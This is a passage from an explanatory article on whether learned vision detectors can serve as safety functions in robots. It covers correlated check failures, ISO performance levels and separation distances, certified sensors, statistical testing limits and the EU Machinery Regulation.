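If each check misses 10 percent of hands (p = 0.1) and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both checks miss 1 percent of hands. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. The second check then misses 55 percent of the hands that the first one missed, compared with 10 percent when errors are independent.

A shared camera can easily produce a correlation of this size. Suppose 5 percent of the hands are hidden from the camera, so every check that uses its images misses them. Each check also misses 5.3 percent of the visible hands, independently of the other checks, so it misses about 10 percent of all hands. The table shows how many hands a robot would miss with different combinations of checks.

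| Checks | Hands missed by all of them |
|---|---|
| One check using the camera | 10% |
| Two checks using the camera | 5.3% |
| Three checks using the camera | 5.0% |
| Two checks using the camera and an independent sensor that misses 20% of hands | 1.1% |

The third camera-based check adds almost nothing, because the remaining misses are hands the camera can't see. The independent sensor helps far more, even though it misses twice as many hands as a camera-based check when each is used alone.

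RoboGuard derives its constraints from a world model that relies on the detector, so when the detector misses a hand, the constraints always omit it too. Guardian and Safe-Guard use the images directly, so they can catch a visible hand that the detector missed. Glare or a dirty lens could still affect all three systems.

An engineer can measure how often two checks miss the same hand by running both on the same test images. If each check misses 100 of 1,000 hands and their errors are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same hands. If both miss 55 of the same hands, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The test images should include hidden hands and bad light, because these conditions make checks fail together.

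Adding checks also causes more unnecessary stops. If either of two independent checks can stop the arm, and each wrongly rejects 5 percent of safe movements, together they stop almost 10 percent of them.

### Depth and contact sensors

A depth sensor measures where surfaces are, so software can steer the arm around a solid object without identifying it. This can protect a hand that the detector missed or labelled "cloth", which is one reason certified protective devices often measure distance too. But a depth camera mounted beside the colour camera has almost the same view, so the same cereal box can block both. A sensor on the other side of the table would be less likely to be blocked at the same time.

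Depth sensors also miss some objects, particularly glass. In their navigation tests, Kumar and colleagues assumed that lidar misses glass 18.8 percent of the time, a figure they took from earlier measurements. In tests with staged hazards on the real arm, 19 of 60 runs remained hazardous with a depth-based collision check, compared with 6 with Safe-Guard.

Geometric checks and learned predictions also catch different hazards. Shan and colleagues tested a collision check that received the exact shape and position of everything in the simulator. Over 400 trials, it reduced the number with an unwanted contact from 52 to 11, but the number in which an object fell or lost its support only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard reduced the falls and losses of support to 25. A geometric check would not stop the arm when a mug is about to slip out of the gripper, because the mug is not on a collision course with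 anything.

Contact sensors measure force in the arm's joints or pressure on its surface. They work without light, object labels or a clear view, so their errors should have little in common with the camera's. But they respond only after the arm has touched something. If the arm moves at 0.25 m per second and takes 0.1 seconds to stop, it can travel up to 25 mm after first contact. With a padded gripper, that may only push a person's hand aside. If the gripper is holding a knife or a full mug of hot coffee, the first touch can injure someone.

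## Can a learned detector be the safeguard that protects people?

The kitchen robot uses its detector to find mugs. If it also relies on the detector to stop the arm when a hand is in the way, the detector performs a safety function. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk.

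The same network can serve as a safeguard or do ordinary work, depending on what the rest of the robot does with its output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop as an example of a safety component. Software that only makes a product more efficient or convenient has no safety function, but under the draft it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger somebody. One example is AI designed to reduce a crop sprayer's chemical use that may not account for people nearby.

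### The death in South Korea

In November 2023 a robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check this one. According to the news agency Yonhap, the robot apparently misidentified him as a box of vegetables and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

Police gave the Associated Press a different account. The local head of investigations described a simple machine that stacks boxes on pallets, not an advanced robot with AI. Another officer said security footage showed the man approaching while carrying a box, which may have triggered the sensor. That officer rejected the idea that the robot had confused a person with a box.

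These accounts don't establish what kind of sensor the robot had, whether a learned detector was involved, or why the arm could move with someone within reach. The last matters most for safety. A sensor that finds boxes isn't designed to protect people, however well it works, so a technician inside the cell needs some other protection.

### How often can a safeguard fail?

Industrial standards express the required reliability as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and the IEC standards use safety integrity levels (SIL). The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

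| Performance level | Corresponding SIL | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| PL b | SIL 1 | 3 to 10 |
| PL c | SIL 1 | 1 to 3 |
| PL d | SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| PL e | SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

A million hours is 114 years of continuous operation.

A new version of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has been available since February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the standard's committee, lists some of its default levels for safety functions. The protective stop, which halts the arm when a safety device detects someone, needs PL d or SIL 2, as does the function that limits the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second. The emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1. A designer can depart from these defaults but must justify the change with a more extensive risk assessment.

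The new version also adds a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and these usually need only PL b. For other robots, one permitted option is a limit of 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*.

### How far away does the person have to be?

A reliable stop is useless if it comes too late. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard ISO 13855, covers where to place safeguards so that the machine stops before a person reaches the danger. Drives and Controls gives the formula:

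S = K × T + D + Z

S is the minimum distance between the edge of the detection zone and the hazard, and it can't be less than 100 mm. K is the person's approach speed, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. D (written DDS in the standard) allows for how far somebody can reach into the zone before the device responds, and Z covers other factors such as measurement error.

Suppose a person walks towards the kitchen robot at 1,600 mm per second, the usual figure for walking. The small YOLO-World on the moving robot described earlier needed 0.21 seconds per detection, or up to 0.42 seconds if the person appeared just after an image. If the arm takes another 0.30 seconds to stop, T is 0.72 seconds. With 850 mm for reaching and 100 mm for measurement error (both invented), the distance is

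S = 1,600 × 0.72 + 850 + 100 = 2,102 mm.

The arm has to begin braking while the person is still 2.1 m from the area it can reach. A scanner that responds in 0.08 seconds would reduce this distance to about 1.56 m. For a device mounted above the robot, like the camera in the kitchen example, DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) describes how to apply the standard to a cylindrical detection zone with a cone on top. DGUV is the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

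Neither distance helps someone sitting at the table with a hand beside the mug. If the robot had to stay 1.5 m away from people, it could never clear the table during breakfast. ISO 10218 therefore also allows power and force limiting, in which the arm may touch a person but not hard enough to injure them. According to IBF Solutions, the limits differ between a body part that can move away and one that the robot traps against something. They also cover pressure, which matters most for sharp edges on a tool or workpiece.

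Such an arm can avoid crushing the hand without detecting it. The Machinery Regulation also requires the manufacturer to remove or minimise the hazard through design before adding protective devices. But when the gripper holds a knife or hot coffee, the robot still has to detect where people are.

### Which sensors have certificates?

Most certified devices check whether anything is in a zone that should be empty, without recognising people. The table compares two of these devices with a camera that uses AI to detect people.

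| Device | What it measures | Certified level |
|---|---|---|
| Sick safeVisionary2 | distance, from the travel time of light | PL c |
| Sonair ADAR | distance, from ultrasound | PL d, SIL 2 |
| Invanta NeuraSafe | people in a camera image | SIL 1 |

Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes Sick's camera, which protects a three-dimensional zone, whereas older laser scanners covered only a flat one. Begg's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (2026) covers Sonair's ultrasonic sensor. The sensor's certificate, exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), defines its safety function as detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size. The sensor doesn't need to label what it detects, so it can't mislabel it, but it can miss objects that are too small.

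An AI camera can be certified for safety. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (April 2025) announced that its sensor had reached SIL 1 under the functional safety standard EN 61508, and called it the first camera sensor of its kind to do so. The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník reports that the testing organisation TÜV issued the certificate and that the sensor can replace a fence around a robot. The sensor slows the robot when somebody enters an outer zone and stops it when they enter an inner one.

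SIL 1 is one level below the default for a protective stop. It would suit a very weak robot, or an application whose designer can show that a lower level is enough. The announcement also doesn't include a miss rate, so readers can't tell how often the camera misses a crouching person or somebody behind a box.

The IEC has a separate standard for sensors that protect people, IEC 62998, which ties its performance classes to the PL and SIL scales. According to BSI, the British standards body, it particularly emphasizes dependable detection under different environmental conditions, indoors and outdoors. In public places, the sensor may also have to detect things that people bring with them, such as wheelchairs and walking sticks. A detector trained mainly on people walking unaided could fail there even if its average score is good.

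### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a company wants to prove by testing alone that its detector meets the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is

e^(−λN).

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

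upper bound ≈ 3 / N.

After 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the company can therefore claim only that the rate is probably below 3 per 1,000 hours. The table shows how many hours without a dangerous failure each limit requires.

| Limit per hour | Hours without a failure | One robot, day and night | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (PL b) | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million (PL d) | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
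| 1 in 10 million (PL e) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |

A single failure raises the testing required for PL d from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours. By comparison, 120 ten-minute jobs, a large experiment for robotics research, add up to 20 hours. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.15 per hour, or 150,000 times the limit.

The failure-free hours also have to come from conditions similar to the robot's future work. If an arm runs all night in an empty hall, those hours don't test whether the detector can find a person. If the company retrains the network, hours from the old version are weak evidence for the new one, which may miss people that the old one found.

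Manufacturers of conventional safety devices calculate the failure rate instead of testing for 342 years. They base the calculation on the known failure rates of electronic parts, the use of duplicate circuits, and how quickly a self-test finds a fault. This works because the failures they are calculating come from broken parts. A learned detector can miss someone who is bending down to tie a shoe even though nothing is broken, and it will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image.

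Safety engineers call this a systematic failure, and the standards control it mainly through requirements for how the device is designed and tested. The Sonair certificate, for example, rates systematic and random failures separately. A detector with a very low hourly rate of hardware faults may therefore still miss people often.

### Why accuracy per image doesn't settle the matter

The percentage of images in which a detector finds a person does not show how long that person may go undetected. At ten images a second, a detector with a 99.9 percent detection rate misses someone who stays in view for an hour in 36 of 36,000 images. If those misses are scattered, each delays the robot's reaction by a tenth of a second. If they are consecutive, the person is undetected for 3.6 seconds, long enough to walk almost 6 m.

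In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS tried to connect a per-image rate to a safety requirement. They used three ceiling cameras to monitor a robot arm that has to stop for people but keep working when an automated transport vehicle passes. Their test set has 2,520 images with 7,532 labelled people, many of them deliberately hard to detect, and the detector missed 1,897 people (25 percent).

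Their target was PL b, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They reasoned that if the robot overlooks a person only when the detector misses them in nine images in a row, the chance is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million, which is below 1 in 100,000. They note that this holds only if the misses are statistically independent.

The calculation also wrongly compares a probability per group of nine images with a limit per hour. At an assumed ten images a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. Even if misses were independent, the expected number of complete misses for a person in view throughout would be 4,000 × 0.000004, or about 0.016 per hour. That is one every 61 hours and about 1,600 times the limit.

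Waiting for more images also takes time. In the distance example, if the detector found a person only in the ninth image, that person would have 8 × 0.21 = 1.68 more seconds to approach. The required distance would grow from 2.1 m to about 4.8 m.

The earlier results on blind spots suggest that the misses aren't independent in practice. Kurzidem and colleagues found that the dangerous cases fell into three groups: people hidden by something, such as a box they were carrying; people in unusual poses; and people who looked unusual, such as someone in a fire protection suit. All of these conditions last much longer than nine images, and the detector may miss someone in such a suit for a whole shift.

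Counting approaches is more informative than counting images, because each approach counts only once, however many images the camera takes. If 3,000 people walk up to the arm in a test and it stops in time for all of them, the same rule gives an upper bound of 1 failure in 1,000 approaches. At ten approaches an hour, that allows up to one failure every 100 hours. Proving a rate below one failure in a million hours would take 30 million approaches without a failure, so testing alone still isn't enough.

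### What European law will require

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its list of higher-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an independent body has to assess these. Conventional devices that detect people are on a less strict list, so manufacturers can assess these devices themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU has officially recognised for this purpose.

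It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a YOLO model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The testing company Intertek thinks it may, because the model acquired its behaviour through training even if its parameters no longer change. *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, from DTI, a Danish institute whose certification body assesses such products, gives the example of a safety camera that detects people around robots. A manufacturer would be unwise to assume that the term excludes models with fixed parameters.

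Several of the regulation's technical requirements bear directly on detectors:

- Control systems have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risks make this appropriate. For a camera in a public place, that could well include printed patches.
- The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could be dangerous.
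- Machines with self-evolving behaviour have to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year.
- Protective devices have to remain fully effective or give a stop command.

A learned detector will have the most trouble meeting the last requirement. Software can recognise a failed camera or a covered lens and stop the arm, but not when the detector has missed a hand, so nothing triggers the stop.

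The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed these rules in July 2026. Until then, a learned safety component in a machine would have had to meet the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The amendment instead requires the Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French occupational safety organisation, notes that the effect will depend on the exact wording, which the Commission still has to adopt.

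The amendment also revises the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which legislators thought was too broad. Under the amendment's explanatory text, systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience or automation don't have a safety function. A company that sells a detector only for finding mugs will therefore have a stronger argument that it isn't a safety component. This makes it more important that nobody uses the same detector to protect people's hands.

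The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover, so it may not apply to a kitchen robot for the home. It also excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, where most of the robots in the studies above operate. Standards lag behind the law. Kurzidem and colleagues found no consolidated standard for machine learning in safety functions outside automated driving, though one for AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was in preparation.

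### Keep it out, or give it a backup?

Some safety specialists want to keep learned models out of the safety function. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Bearman, states this position in its title. The statistics above support it. An engineer can explain why a distance sensor stops the arm and list the ways the sensor can fail, but nobody can predict every case in which a neural network will miss a person. Under this approach, the learned detector is used to plan the work, and a simpler certified device stops the arm regardless of the detector's output.

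Others accept a learned detector in the safety function if something simpler backs it up. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a project to build such a system by combining AI with rule-based detection. The main benefit of AI is that it can distinguish people from other things, whereas a distance sensor stops the arm for every passing transport vehicle, which may tempt workers to bypass the sensor.

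Kurzidem and colleagues chose motion detection without AI as their backup. It can detect a worker in a fire protection suit walking towards the arm. But if a worker has collapsed beside the robot, the learned detector could miss them because their pose is unusual, and the backup could miss them because they aren't moving. A distance sensor would be a better backup in that case, since it responds to anything that takes up space.

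Much of the disagreement depends on what the learned detector is allowed to do. If it can only add stops to those of a certified device, its misses leave people no less protected than before, provided that nobody relaxes the other safeguards because of it. It can then catch things the certified device misses, such as a hand reaching over the flat zone of a laser scanner. For this use, the company needs only a false alarm rate that the staff will tolerate, rather than three million hours of evidence.

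The requirement is much harder to meet if the detector can cancel a stop. Suppose a distance sensor reports an object, but the arm keeps moving because the detector has labelled it a vehicle. If the detector gives this label to 1 person in 1,000, and 20 people enter the zone every hour, the arm fails to stop for somebody about once every 50 hours. Staying below one failure in a million hours would require an error rate below 1 in 20 million people. The distance sensor doesn't lower the failure rate, because the software overrides it after it has detected the person.

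Letting detectors cancel stops also brings most of the economic benefit, so companies will want to allow it. A safer compromise is to let the detector cancel a stop only when a mistake could do little harm. For example, the arm could continue past a supposed vehicle at a speed and force that would not injure a person. In the kitchen, the robot could keep clearing empty mugs when the detector reports no hands nearby, but leave the knives and hot coffee until a sensor that doesn't depend on labels has confirmed that the space is empty.
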